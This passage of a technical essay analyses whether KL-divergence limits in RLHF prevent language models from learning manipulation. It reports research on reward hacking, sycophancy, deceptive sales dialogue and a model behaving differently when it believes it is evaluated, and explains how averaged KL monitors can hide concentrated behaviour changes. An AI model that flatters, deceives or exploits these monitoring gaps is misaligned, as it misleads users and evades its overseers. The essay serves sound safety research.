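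Nobody can yet build this imitator for language. It has to compare an enormous number of hypotheses, and Cohen and colleagues know of no practical way to approximate the calculation. Training several models and taking the lowest probability that any of them assigns might be a start, but they are reluctant to recommend this where a catastrophe is possible unless there is a strong argument that the models cover all the relevant hypotheses. The protection also covers only things the demonstrators never do, so an imitator of people who sometimes flatter may correctly learn to give flattery some probability.

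In an online discussion of the paper by Cohen and colleagues, one commenter objected that the plan works only until somebody wants an AI system to do what people can't. Another answered that if developers can extend their past rewards to a new situation, they can probably extend their idea of normal behaviour too. One reply was that rewards extend to more situations, because a person can recognize a cure for malaria without recognizing each step towards it as something they might have done. Cohen and colleagues accept part of the original objection, saying that any KL limit strict enough to exclude radically inhuman behaviour could also limit superhuman ability.

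### One rare answer with an extreme score

The problem that Kwa and colleagues describe doesn't depend on how well the reference model imitates people. They write the proxy reward as the sum of an answer's real quality and an error, and their results depend on how quickly very large errors become rare. The error is light-tailed if the probability that it exceeds t eventually falls at least as fast as some exponential, such as e^(−t), and heavy-tailed if that probability falls more slowly than every exponential. Under a heavy-tailed power law such as 1/t³, an error ten times as large is only a thousand times as rare.

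Consider a policy that copies the reference model except that it raises the total probability of answers scoring at least t to 10/t. These answers add about ten points or more to the average reward, since they score at least t and appear with probability 10/t. The KL cost is roughly

(10/t) · ln [ (10/t) / (reference probability of scoring at least t) ].

The table gives the exact cost for two kinds of tail.

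| Score t | How often the policy reaches it | KL cost if the tail is 1/t³ | KL cost if the tail is e^(−t) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1 in 100 | 0.15 nats | 9.9 nats |
| 10,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 0.02 nats | 10.0 nats |
| 1,000,000 | 1 in 100,000 | 0.0003 nats | 10.0 nats |

With the exponential tail, extreme answers are so improbable under the reference model that giving them less often doesn't reduce the KL distance. With the power law, the KL distance falls towards zero while the gain stays at ten points or more. Even for a gain of a million points, a high enough t brings the KL distance as close to zero as desired. If the high scores come from error, and real quality is light-tailed, the average quality of the answers ends up no better than the reference model's. Kwa and colleagues call this catastrophic Goodhart, after Goodhart's law, the saying that a measure stops being a good measure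 once it becomes a target.

The formula for the optimal policy under a KL penalty applies only when the sum Z is finite. With heavy-tailed rewards, Z is infinite for every β, so no optimal policy exists and the formula gives no protection. A language model with a token limit has a finite number of possible answers, so their scores have a maximum. But the argument still matters in practice if a few scores are large enough to behave like a heavy tail.

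The theorem shows only that such policies exist. Training would still have to find one, and an answer with a reference probability of 10⁻¹⁸ is very unlikely to appear in two million samples. Kwa and colleagues think that with a fixed penalty, the reward and the KL divergence would more likely grow together, which might allow quality to improve. They are more worried about training that holds the KL divergence at a chosen value. They imagine a policy that can adjust the quality of its ordinary answers, how often it exploits the reward, and how extreme those exploits are. Once the exploits earn most of the reward, the policy can make them more extreme without exceeding the chosen KL divergence by lowering the quality of its ordinary answers.

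For manipulation, the rare extreme answer would be a message that an evaluator scores thousands of times higher than any honest message. A labeler who ranks answers or rates them from one to seven can't give such a score directly, but a learned reward model might, because its output usually has no upper limit. Limiting the reward would prevent catastrophic Goodhart, but Kwa and colleagues point out that this can introduce other errors. For example, a trading system with capped rewards would have no more incentive to avoid a ruinous loss than a large one.

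Kwa and colleagues tested whether two real reward models have heavy tails. One was based on Pythia and had 1.4 billion parameters, and the other, Starling, had 7 billion. They scored 30,000 strings of random tokens with each model, and used Starling to score 16,000 texts written by the chat version of Llama 2. The scores looked light-tailed, except that the plots of Starling's scores for random tokens were ambiguous. An automated search for high-scoring strings also found no way to gain much reward at a small KL divergence. A policy that used the best string from the search one percent of the time would have a KL divergence of 13.35 nats from the chat model and gain only about 0.02 points of reward.

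These tests make the extreme case less likely for ordinary reward models, but they cover only two models, and the search examined a tiny fraction of the more than 10²⁰⁰⁰ possible strings. *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) also describes common open reward models as often approximately light-tailed on familiar prompts. But when the researchers trained a policy to exploit a reward model's weaknesses under a KL penalty, the policy's scores developed a heavier upper tail. Light tails in ordinary samples may therefore not persist once training exploits the reward model's errors.

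### When the error depends on the quality

Kwa and colleagues show that if quality and error are independent and both light-tailed, and quality has no upper limit, then average quality rises without limit as the KL penalty shrinks. Under these conditions, a very high score is likely to reflect high quality as well as a favourable error. If the error is heavy-tailed, one huge error is by far the most likely explanation of a very high score.

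Kwa and colleagues doubt that independence holds in practice. Gao and colleagues (2023) had found that real quality eventually falls as training pushes a proxy reward higher, which shouldn't happen if the errors are light-tailed and independent. The reward models that Kwa and colleagues tested looked light-tailed, so they suspect the errors aren't independent. They also show that assumptions weaker than independence may not be enough. In their example, quality follows a standard normal distribution, and the score is perfectly accurate except for answers with quality between −1 and 1, where it has a random error with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 2. Extremely high scores then come almost entirely from middling answers with large positive errors, so average quality can't end up above 1, however high a score the developer demands.

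El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, also concluded that the outcome depends critically on the tail of the error, and they too assumed that the error is independent of quality. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, drop that assumption. When quality and error jointly follow a normal distribution, they find that average quality among answers with proxy reward above a high threshold m is approximately

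m · (a + c) / (a + b + 2c),

where a is the variance of quality, b is the variance of the error, and c is their covariance, which is negative if errors tend to be larger for worse answers. If quality varies more than the error does, the fraction is always positive, and a higher proxy reward still brings better answers.

The condition about the variances is essential. With a = 1, b = 4 and c = −1.5, the fraction is −0.25, so each extra point of proxy reward comes with a quarter-point loss in quality, even though both tails are light. This could happen with an evaluator who is easily charmed, if the most charming answers tend to be the least accurate. Majka and El-Mhamdi also construct a case in which the error is heavy-tailed and tends to be large when quality is low. Optimizing the proxy then drives quality to its minimum, whereas with an independent error quality would only stop improving.

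Training can cause harm even when reward scores aren't extreme. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) treats the reward as a weighted sum of an answer's true acceptability and a spurious component. It includes a two-answer example in which KL-penalized training makes acceptable answers less common even though the reward had looked predictive. The formula for the optimal policy shows how this can happen. Suppose candid answers are acceptable 80 percent of the time and flattering ones 50 percent, but the proxy reward is 0.5 for candid answers and 0.7 for flattering ones. If the reference model flatters 10 percent of the time and β is 0.1, the optimal policy flatters 45 percent of the time. The share of acceptable answers falls from 77 to 66 percent, though the KL distance is only 0.41 nats. Because flattery was already common in the reference model, training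 can cause this harm just by making it more frequent.

### Stricter penalties and more cautious rewards

KL divergence is a poor guard against rare extreme answers because it is an average, and a large log ratio counts for little if the policy seldom gives the answer. Zhang and colleagues propose Rényi divergence, which gives large ratios more weight. The version of order 2 is

log Σ π(y)² / π_ref(y).

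The policy in the last row of the power-law table has a KL divergence of 0.0003 nats but a Rényi divergence of about 18 nats, and the Rényi divergence keeps rising as the extreme answers become rarer. Zhang and colleagues prove that limiting Rényi divergence also limits the gain in reward for a broad class of heavy-tailed rewards, but this class does not include power laws.

They tested the idea on a language model with 1.5 billion parameters. They trained it on scores from a small reward model and used a stronger reward model, not used in training, as a proxy for real quality. To create heavy tails artificially, they raised the training scores to a high power while keeping their signs. An eighth power, for example, turns scores of 2 and 3 into 256 and 6,561. Under a KL penalty, the stronger model's scores rose and then collapsed as the policy moved away from its reference. Under Rényi penalties,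 they generally rose and then levelled off. The experiment shows that heavy tails can cause this collapse in KL-penalized training, but not how often heavy tails occur. The stronger reward model also makes errors, so its scores are an imperfect measure of quality.

Other measures of distance can be worse than KL. Cohen and colleagues consider total variation distance, which adds up the differences between probabilities and ignores their ratios. If this distance is limited, the best policy makes only reward-maximizing actions more likely, even if the reference model is a perfect copy of a trusted person. A limit on Rényi divergence avoids this problem, but their theorem about new situations still applies. The proof bounds the log ratio for every course of action, which also bounds the Rényi divergence of every order. A quantilizer that drew its actions from the same predictor would be vulnerable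 for the same reason, unless it allowed only very small increases in probability.

Some later work makes the reward model cautious instead of the imitator. *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) adjusts a reward model so that it no longer overestimates answers unlike those it was trained on. Policies did much better with a KL penalty than without one under the original reward model, but they did better without the penalty under the pessimistic version. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) applies the same principle when a system draws several answers and keeps the one with the highest score, though its proofs cover a deliberately simplified setting, not a realistic model of language. This caution helps when the scorer's estimate for an unfamiliar answer is uncertain. It would do much less about flattery that evaluators have often seen and consistently prefer, because the estimate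 of how much they like it would have little uncertainty.

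## How far a KL limit lets a rare behaviour grow

On the selection view, a KL limit keeps strange answers rare. Cohen and colleagues reply that a limit of a few nats still allows some of them to become common. Arithmetic can settle part of this disagreement. If we know how often the reference model shows a behaviour, we can calculate the smallest KL distance at which a policy could show it at a given higher rate.

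### The minimum cost of a behaviour

Sort the possible answers to a prompt into two groups, those that flatter the user and those that don't. Let p be the probability that the reference model flatters, and q the probability that the policy does. The calculation has four steps:

1. For a flattering answer y, π(y) is q times the probability of y among the policy's flattering answers. Likewise, π_ref(y) is p times its probability among the reference model's flattering answers. The log ratio for y is therefore ln(q/p) plus a term that compares how the two models choose among flattering answers.
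2. Averaged over the policy's flattering answers, that extra term is itself a KL divergence, so it can't be negative. Flattering answers therefore contribute at least q ln(q/p).
3. By the same reasoning, the other answers contribute at least (1 − q) ln[(1 − q)/(1 − p)].
4. Adding the two contributions gives **KL(π ‖ π_ref) ≥ q ln(q/p) + (1 − q) ln[(1 − q)/(1 − p)]**.

*Potential emergence in LLM agents* (Song and Zhu, 2026) uses this decomposition to study how training changes an agent's choices. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (Dymetman, 2026) derives the same minimum KL divergence for rewards that are either 0 or 1, and shows that a policy can reach it exactly. The policy does this by changing only how often it flatters, while keeping the relative probabilities among flattering answers, and among all other answers, the same. Making flattery certain requires a KL divergence of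 at least ln(1/p).

The table gives the minimum cost in nats.

| Probability under the reference model | To reach 1% | To reach 10% | To reach 50% | To reach certainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 0 | 0.14 | 1.6 | 4.6 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.01 | 0.37 | 2.8 | 6.9 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.04 | 0.60 | 3.9 | 9.2 |
| 1 in a million | 0.08 | 1.06 | 6.2 | 13.8 |
| 10⁻¹⁵⁰ | 3.4 | 34 | 172 | 345 |

The KL divergence needed to make a behaviour more common rises only with the logarithm of its initial rarity. Making a behaviour certain takes 4.6 more nats if it starts out 100 times rarer. Raising it to a small share q of answers takes little divergence because q multiplies the logarithm.

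With a KL limit of 10 nats, a policy could raise a one-in-a-million behaviour to 76 percent of its answers. It could raise an answer with a probability of 10⁻¹⁵⁰ to only about 3 percent, though that would still be about 30,000 answers for every million people who asked. The selection view is therefore right that a tight limit stops a policy from making an extremely improbable answer its usual one, but the same limit gives little protection against manipulation that is merely uncommon in the reference model.

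A real policy's KL distance from the reference model is usually above the minimum, because training also changes its tone, length and choice of words. Dymetman gives a small example of a policy that can't reach the minimum. It writes three-token sequences and earns a reward if the first token matches the last, but it chooses each token based only on the one before. It can't reproduce the reference model's full range of correct sequences, so under a weak enough penalty it gives the same sequence more than 99 percent of the time. Similarly, a network that learns to flatter might repeat a few stock compliments, and the lost variety would add to its KL distance. A measured KL distance therefore limits how common any behaviour can have become, but doesn't show which behaviours changed.

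### Why a small change in the penalty can matter so much

With a KL penalty, how often a behaviour appears depends on how much extra reward it earns. Suppose the reference model shows a behaviour once in 10,000 answers, and the evaluator gives those answers one point more than all others. The odds of the behaviour under the optimal policy are then exp(1/β) times the reference model's odds, by the reweighting formula from Korbak and colleagues, where β is the weight of the penalty.

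| β | Odds multiplied by | Share of answers | KL distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 148 | 1.5% | 0.06 nats |
| 0.1 | 22,000 | 69% | 5.7 nats |
| 0.05 | 485 million | 99.998% | 9.2 nats |

Halving β squares the multiplier. As long as the multiplier is much smaller than 10,000, the behaviour stays rare. Once it is much larger, the behaviour takes over. The share reaches half when

β = reward advantage / ln[(1 − p)/p],

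which is about 0.109 here. Lowering β from 0.143 to 0.088 takes the behaviour from 10 percent of answers to 90 percent. At β = 0.3 it would appear only about once in 360 answers, so a developer who relaxed the penalty gradually might see little warning.

This threshold falls only slowly as a behaviour gets rarer. It is 0.072 for a behaviour with a starting probability of one in a million and 0.0029 for one with a starting probability of 10⁻¹⁵⁰. Dymetman makes a related point about common behaviours. A developer who wants 90 percent of answers to be correct needs a β of about 0.23 if the reference model is right 10 percent of the time, but 0.45 if it is right half the time. It is therefore hard to predict from β alone how far a behaviour will spread. The spread also depends on the units of the reward, since doubling every score has the same effect as halving β.

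*Rate or Fate?* (2026) analyses training on noisy rewards and finds that, without a KL penalty, the share of bad answers goes to either zero or one. With a penalty, it settles somewhere in between, but that could still mean 99.998 percent of answers are bad. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) likewise says the penalty only opposes the pressure towards collapse, and warns that developers must tune it carefully.

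Song and Zhu tested the reweighting formula on the open language model Qwen3.5-9B. They trained it to choose the next test in a safety evaluation, or the next step in checking a physics problem, and fixed the reward for each choice in advance. The formula's predicted changes correlated with the measured changes at 0.76 in the safety task and 0.89 in the physics task. But they had to fit a scale factor to each task to get this agreement. The models had moved as if β were 3.0 to 3.5 times its nominal value, which Song and Zhu attribute to the limited number of training steps and samples. When they repeated the safety task with a strong enough penalty, the factor was close to one.

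The difference could be large near the threshold. In the one-in-10,000 example, a nominal β of 0.1 that acted like 0.3 would leave the behaviour at 0.28 percent instead of 69 percent. Unfinished training can thus keep the behaviour rarer than the penalty alone would, but further training could remove that protection. The experiments offered the model at most seven choices at a time, so they provide little evidence about very rare behaviour.

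Song and Zhu also replaced the reference model after each round of training with the policy that round produced. If every round reaches its optimum, m rounds at the same β have the same effect as one round at β/m. In the one-in-10,000 example, four rounds at β = 0.4 would raise the behaviour's rate to 0.12, 1.5, 15 and finally 69 percent. The final policy would be 5.7 nats from the original model, but a developer who measured only the distance from each round's reference would never see more than 0.72 nats.

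### Best-of-n sampling

Instead of using reinforcement learning, some developers draw n answers from the reference model and keep the one with the highest score. Researchers had commonly taken the KL divergence of this method to be exactly ln n − (n − 1)/n. Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, prove that this formula is only an upper bound. With two equally likely answers, for instance, the true divergence never exceeds ln 2 (0.69 nats), while the formula grows without limit as n increases. The formula is accurate when every answer is so improbable that n draws rarely contain the same one twice, as is often the case with long texts.

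Suppose each draw has a one in 1,000 chance of containing a behaviour that the evaluator always prefers. The output then contains that behaviour whenever at least one of the n draws does, which has a probability of 1 − 0.999ⁿ.

| n | Share of outputs | Minimum KL for that share | Upper limit on total KL |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 1.6% | 0.03 nats | 1.8 nats |
| 100 | 9.5% | 0.34 nats | 3.6 nats |
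| 1,000 | 63% | 3.7 nats | 5.9 nats |

With best-of-n at n = 16, nearly all of the KL comes from choosing among answers that don't show the behaviour. A policy with the same KL of 1.8 nats could raise the behaviour's rate to 36 percent if it changed only how often the behaviour appears. Best-of-n can't do this, because it never makes any answer more than n times as likely. Two policies at the same KL distance can therefore show the behaviour at very different rates.

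Rényi divergence, the stricter measure that Zhang and colleagues recommend, does distinguish best-of-16 from the policy that shows the behaviour 36 percent of the time. *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* (2024) gives an upper limit on this divergence for best-of-n, which is 2.1 nats for order 2 and n = 16. The other policy's divergence is 4.9 nats.

### What an average can hide

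KL divergence adds up over the tokens of an answer. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* explains that the usual implementation applies a penalty at each token, based on that token's log ratio, and gives the reward model's score at the end. A monitor that reports the average per token can make a large total look small. For example, an average of 0.02 nats per token is 10 nats over a 500-token answer.

The KL divergence also depends on where the change happens. *Don't Peek at the Answer* (2026) proves, for one method of training on reasoning problems, that the divergence grows at least in proportion to length if a policy departs from the reference at a constant fraction of positions. A new tone that affects every sentence would be a change of this kind.

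Changing an answer's direction at the start can require much less KL divergence. For example, a reference model might open with "You're absolutely right" one percent of the time and then usually defend the user's opinion. A policy that always opened this way but was otherwise identical would have a total KL divergence of 4.6 nats, or 0.009 nats per token over 500 tokens. In Cohen and colleagues' experiment, most of the silent teacher's KL divergence also came from the initial switch.

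Developers usually average the KL divergence over prompts as well. Suppose a policy's divergence is 9.2 nats on 2 percent of prompts and zero on the rest. The average is 0.18 nats, although a one-in-10,000 behaviour may have become certain on the affected prompts. If those prompts come from people who are unusually easy to flatter, a low average would hide the harm to them.

A limit on the average KL allows this concentration because KL left unused on ordinary prompts can be used on the affected ones. With a KL penalty, the extra reward on each affected prompt must outweigh β times 9.2 nats, however little the policy changes elsewhere. This assumes that the network can learn a separate response to those prompts. A developer who wants to detect such a change should therefore check the highest KL values on individual prompts, not just the mean.

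### KL distances in real training

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured how quality changes as a policy moves away from its starting point. Human judgements would have been too expensive, so a reward model with 6 billion parameters stood in for people. They used this "gold" model to compare 100,000 pairs of answers and trained smaller proxy reward models on most of the comparisons. They then optimized GPT-3 policies against the proxies, using either best-of-n or reinforcement learning without a KL penalty. The gold score first rose and then fell as the policy moved further away. With d as the square root of the KL distance, the curves closely followed

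- **Best-of-n:** gold score = d(a − b·d)
- **Reinforcement learning:** gold score = d(a − b·ln d)

where the constants a and b differ between the two methods. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula from experiments with up to 1,000 answers, about 6 nats. It then correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000 answers, about 10 nats.

One of their examples is the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" The best of 10 answers, according to the proxy, was a sponge. The best of 100 was a tornado, which the proxy scored at 0.90 against 0.23 for the sponge, while the gold score fell from 0.48 to −0.34. (Results for single questions were erratic, and the rise and fall was clear only in the averages.)

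Reinforcement learning took the model much further in KL distance than best-of-n did, both when improving the answers and when making them worse. Gao and colleagues conclude that KL distance is a poor way to compare how strongly different methods optimize. They also note that a very small but well-aimed change could substantially alter behaviour while keeping KL small.

In separate runs, they added a KL penalty. The penalty raised the proxy score at a given distance from the starting model but did not measurably improve the gold score. Its effect on quality was similar to that of stopping training early. They caution that this result may depend on their training settings.

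These experiments can't show how much KL divergence a model needs to manipulate people. The gold model was correct by definition, so nobody could be misled into preferring a worse answer. Gao and colleagues list this as a limitation and give the example of labelers who choose answers that only appear to do what they want. They also thought their models were too weak to actively manipulate the proxy, and warned that the curves might not hold for more capable systems.

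*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues, 2024) reports a similar rise and fall in methods that train directly on ranked pairs of answers, without a separate reward model. The best known of these methods is direct preference optimization (DPO), in which β again controls how far the policy moves. The researchers trained models with 1 billion to 6.9 billion parameters to summarize online posts, using seven values of β, and had GPT-4 judge the summaries. With a loose KL limit, the models did best after training on about a quarter of the data, then got worse.

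One drawback of a tighter limit was that the policy's preferences among answers followed length more closely. Rafailov and colleagues suggest that a model with little room to change relies on simpler features of the data. If so, a strict limit may favour simple ways of pleasing an evaluator over complicated ones, though they tested this only for length.

Distances in nats for preference tuning in 2025 and 2026 are hard to find. Values of β are easier to find, but they come from other kinds of training. Song and Zhu set β to 0.375 in most of their experiments on choosing the next step. *PrAg-PO* (2026) tested 0.04 in training on mathematics and describes it as a strong penalty. This penalty delayed the collapse of training but gave much lower accuracy than the paper's own method. The paper attributes the lower accuracy to the policy staying too close to the base model. Dymetman cites other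 work on long reasoning that recommends removing the penalty.

These coefficients don't measure how far the policies moved. If a behaviour earned one extra point of reward, the optimal policy at β = 0.04 would multiply its odds by e²⁵, about 72 billion. Yet *PrAg-PO* found that this setting held the policy back, so the formula for the optimum is clearly a poor guide to a finite training run. Implementations also scale rewards and average KL over tokens differently, which makes the coefficients harder to compare.

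### Preference and discovery

Whether a policy will become more manipulative depends first on the evaluator, and can't be predicted from the cost formula alone. If the evaluator in the one-in-10,000 example scored manipulative answers one point lower than others, the optimal policy at β = 0.1 would make them about 22,000 times rarer. The same penalty that lets a preferred behaviour become dominant also lets training remove a disliked one almost completely.

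The policy also has to produce the behaviour before the evaluator can reward it. Each training run in Song and Zhu's safety task used 16,384 answers. A behaviour with a constant probability of one in a million would have had a 1.6 percent chance of appearing at all, although raising it to one percent of answers requires a KL divergence of only 0.08 nats. A behaviour with a probability of one in 1,000 would have appeared about 16 times.

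## Whether human text and base models contain manipulative answers

People flatter their employers, oversell used cars, write fraudulent emails and tell frightened relatives that everything will be fine. They do much of this in writing, and base models learn from that writing. A model that predicts such text accurately must give manipulative sentences a realistic probability. If evaluators like some of those sentences, fine-tuning can make them common just by raising their existing probability, and a KL limit does little to prevent this. Raising flattery from 10 percent of answers to 50 percent requires a KL divergence of only 0.51 nats.

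According to this objection, fine-tuning selects among existing behaviours, but that selection is not safe. The objection's strength depends on which kinds of manipulation human text contains and how likely a model is to produce them when it answers as an assistant.

### What human text contains

Ordinary human manipulation, such as flattery, false reassurance and sales pressure, is common in human text, and base models can reproduce it. Marks and colleagues give the example of a story completed by the base version of Claude Sonnet 4.5, in which Linda asks a former colleague for a job reference and he gives her a lukewarm one because he secretly wants the same job. They also cite Templeton and colleagues (2024), who found patterns of network activity that represent sycophancy and secrecy. These patterns are strongly active when a model processes text about people with those traits, and adding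 them artificially makes the assistant sycophantic or secretive.

Human text covers techniques aimed at a particular evaluator less fully than those aimed at people in general. *From Hallucination to Scheming* (2026) distinguishes deceiving users from deceiving a model's testers and its training process. Stories and sales letters contain many examples of misleading a friend or customer, which resembles deceiving a user. The closest human examples of deceiving a tester come from students, job applicants and companies facing an inspection. Exam advice explains how to sound sure of an answer and how to earn marks without knowing much. Writing about AI also describes systems that exploit their scoring or only pretend to share their developers' goals.

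Text describing how a model behaves can affect its behaviour even without demonstrations. Marks and colleagues describe an experiment in which Hua and colleagues (2025) trained a model on documents stating that it adds type hints, a kind of annotation, to its Python code only during evaluations. The model then added type hints when its prompt indicated, directly or indirectly, that it was being evaluated. Type hints are harmless, but a model could learn a harmful habit in the same way.

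A base model may already produce general tactics, such as sounding certain or agreeing with the examiner. But pretraining text usually can't describe one reward model's peculiar errors, because developers train the reward model later. If a particular reward model overrates, say, answers with seven bullet points, the language model would have to learn this by trial during reinforcement learning.

By definition, human text contains no direct examples of manipulation beyond human precedent. A model might still assemble such manipulation from familiar parts, and Cohen and colleagues' argument about short descriptions is one reason not to assume that its probability is negligible. *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* (2026) reports a small experiment that bears on this indirectly. The researchers pretrained models on artificial tasks, varying how often the text showed a "misaligned"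 version of each task, and then briefly trained each model on that version in one narrow case. Earlier exposure had little effect on how widely the misaligned version of an easy task spread to other cases, but it seemed to matter for a harder task. If language models behave similarly, complicated manipulation may need precedents more than simple manipulation does. However, even the least exposed model had seen the misaligned version 32.5 percent of the time, so the experiment didn't test behaviour with no precedent.

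### Sycophancy in base models

Researchers have measured sycophancy, the tendency to agree with users regardless of the truth, more often than other forms of manipulation. Their results for base models conflict, as Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026) discuss in *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*. Perez and colleagues (2022) found that large pretrained models already tended to agree with users' stated opinions, and that training on human feedback neither increased nor removed this tendency. The pseudonymous researcher nostalgebraist (2023) repeated one of their tests, on opinions about language-processing research, with OpenAI base models. These models were at most very slightly sycophantic, while some later instruction-tuned models clearly agreed with users.

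Results for Google's PaLM models fall between these two. *Simple synthetic data reduces sycophancy in large language models* (2023) reports that an instruction-tuned version with 8 billion parameters repeated users' opinions 26 percent more often than its base model. Sycophancy also increased with model size, and Yao and colleagues note that the base models with 62 billion parameters or more were already sycophantic.

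Yao and colleagues suspected that part of the disagreement came from counting changed answers. Suppose one model gives the correct option a probability of 0.6 and a wrong option 0.2, so the log odds in favour of the correct option are ln(0.6/0.2), or 1.1. Another model gives them probabilities of 0.96 and 0.01, so its log odds are 4.6. If a user's suggestion shifts the log odds by 1.5 towards the wrong option in both models, only the first changes its answer. A count of changed answers therefore depends both on how much a suggestion influences a model and on how strongly it favoured its original answer.

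To separate the two, they tested 13 versions of open models from five families, including the base model of each family. They presented multiple-choice questions with and without a sentence such as "I think the answer is B", and measured how far the sentence shifted the log odds towards the suggested answer. Every base model shifted towards that answer, and shifted further when the claim came from a professor than from a stranger who is usually wrong. Later training left the order of these effects almost unchanged. Across ten comparisons between sentences, the same sentence had more effect on the base model and its released descendant in 196 of 200 cases.

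This kind of deference isn't necessarily manipulative, because a professor's opinion is evidence that a good predictor should take into account. Some of the shift doesn't depend on anyone's opinion. The sentence "One of the listed options is B" contains no endorsement of B, but it had between half and all of the effect of the professor's statement.

A different pattern appeared when a model answered first and the user then objected, "Are you sure? I don't think that's right." Yao and colleagues divided the questions into fifths by how firmly each model held its answer. In nearly every fifth, the three base models they could measure dropped a correct answer at most 20 percent of the time. The released assistants dropped more than half of the correct answers they held least firmly and between 6 and 52 percent of those they held most firmly. Yao and colleagues conclude that later training creates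 this behaviour rather than just amplifying something the base models do.

That conclusion is too strong for the KL calculation. Yao and colleagues recorded whether a model's most likely answer changed, but the KL divergence needed to make a behaviour common depends on how probable it already is in the base model. A base model that gives in with probability 0.3 on every question would never appear to change its answer in this test, although a fine-tuned policy could raise that rate to 90 percent with a KL divergence of about 0.8 nats. One of the base models, Llama 3.1, also switched answers about half the time when the user suggested a different one instead of merely objecting, however strongly it had favoured its original answer.

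The study mostly covers models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, two-turn exchanges and single-letter answers. Yao and colleagues also cite recent work with mixed findings. Genadi and colleagues (2026) found that base models with 3 to 4 billion parameters abandoned their answers about half the time after a simple challenge, while Blank and colleagues (2026) found that this behaviour increased mainly during preference training.

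### Deception in conversation

Fewer studies compare deception before and after fine-tuning. In *Evaluating & Reducing Deceptive Dialogue From Language Models with Multi-turn RL* (2025), Abdulhai, Cheng and colleagues had language models talk to each other in four kinds of conversation. In one, a seller who knows a house's true features tries to persuade a buyer to visit it. Another language model judged whether the seller's statements were deceptive, and the researchers also measured how far the buyer's final beliefs were from the truth.

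Without any instruction to deceive, the eight models tested were deceptive in about 26 percent of their turns. Those trained on human feedback averaged 43 percent. These averages don't compare the same model before and after training, and the difference may partly arise because a model that follows its instructions more closely will try harder to persuade the buyer.

*Machine Bullshit* (2025) gives frequencies from before and after training for one model, Llama-3-8b. Before training on human feedback, the model made positive claims in 20.9 percent of cases where the truth was unknown and in 11.8 percent of cases where the truth was negative. Afterwards, the rates were 84.5 and 67.9 percent. The minimum KL divergence needed for either change is about 0.9 nats. The actual policy probably moved further, but even a very tight KL limit would have allowed deception to increase this much.

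### Why the prompt matters

A base model's probability of producing manipulative text depends on the prompt. It might give a deceptive continuation a probability close to one after the opening of a scam email, and close to zero after the heading of a medical reference article. The number of scam emails in its training text is therefore a weak predictor of how it would answer a patient. For fine-tuning, the relevant probability is the one after the kinds of prompts that the assistant receives.

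The format of a prompt affects this probability because it suggests what kind of document the model is continuing. A question by itself could come from an exam, a forum or a novel. Marks and colleagues describe an early method of turning a base model into an assistant by prompting it with fourteen conversations in which an assistant behaves helpfully. These examples should make another helpful answer more likely. If the assistant in them also always agrees with the user, they may make agreement more likely too. Two researchers using different prompts could therefore measure very different rates of sycophancy in the same base model, and both results could be correct for the prompts used.

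Format doesn't explain all the conflicting results. Yao and colleagues tested their models with and without the markers that chat systems use to separate speakers. The markers changed some details but neither created nor removed the main effects. One base model, OLMo-2, stopped giving usable answers in the second turn, which shows how hard it can be to test a base model as if it were an assistant.

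Instruction tuning can also change how likely a behaviour is before KL-penalized training begins. In the Tülu 3 family, the instruction-tuned version was most likely to give in when a user objected, and preference training then made this less common. Strictly limiting how far training could move the model from that version would have helped preserve the tendency. Developers who rely on a KL limit therefore need to measure manipulation in the reference model they use.

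### Estimating a rare behaviour

The upper limit that Wu and colleagues calculated for 8,192 samples without a success has a simple general form. If manipulation has probability p, the chance of seeing none in n independent answers is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 0.05 gives

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ ln(20)/n ≈ 3/n.

If none of n answers sampled from the pretrained model is manipulative, the true probability of a manipulative answer is below about 3/n, with 95 percent confidence. After 1,000 clean answers, that probability could still be 0.003, and a fine-tuned model could then give manipulative answers half the time with a KL divergence of only 2.2 nats from the pretrained model.

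The same formula gives the amount of testing a KL limit requires. To show that a behaviour can't become certain under a limit of 10 nats, a tester needs to establish that p is below e⁻¹⁰ (about one in 22,000), which takes about 66,000 answers without a single instance. A limit of 20 nats requires about 1.5 billion such answers. Even then, the behaviour could still become very common.

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, developed a way to predict behaviour too rare to appear in a test. For each prompt, they estimate the probability that an answer will show the behaviour. Most prompts have very low probabilities, and much of the risk comes from the few with the highest. In their data, the highest probability rose with each tenfold increase in the number of prompts, and its logarithm moved closer to zero by roughly the same factor each time.

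Suppose the riskiest prompt in 100 has a one in a million (10⁻⁶) probability of producing a manipulative answer, and the riskiest in 1,000 has a probability of one in 10,000 (10⁻⁴). The exponent has shrunk by a third, from −6 to −4. If it shrinks by another third with each tenfold increase in prompts, it will be about −2.7 for the riskiest prompt in 10,000 and −1.8 for the riskiest in 100,000, or a probability of about one in 60. Testers could therefore use 1,000 prompts to predict manipulative answers at a larger scale, even if they saw none in the test.

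Jones and colleagues tried this on two Claude models and their base versions, using requests for instructions to make dangerous chemical and biological substances. They used tests with 100 to 1,000 prompts to predict the highest probability among 10,000 to 90,000 prompts. The predictions were within a factor of ten of the actual value 72 percent of the time and too low 34 percent of the time.

The method assumes that the test prompts resemble those users will send, and its forecasts depend heavily on the ten riskiest test prompts. Testers must also be able to recognize the behaviour. Most of these experiments looked for specific outputs or keywords, such as "bleach" in instructions for making chlorine gas. No such keyword identifies flattery, and testers might not recognize an unprecedented form of manipulation.

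### Emergent misalignment

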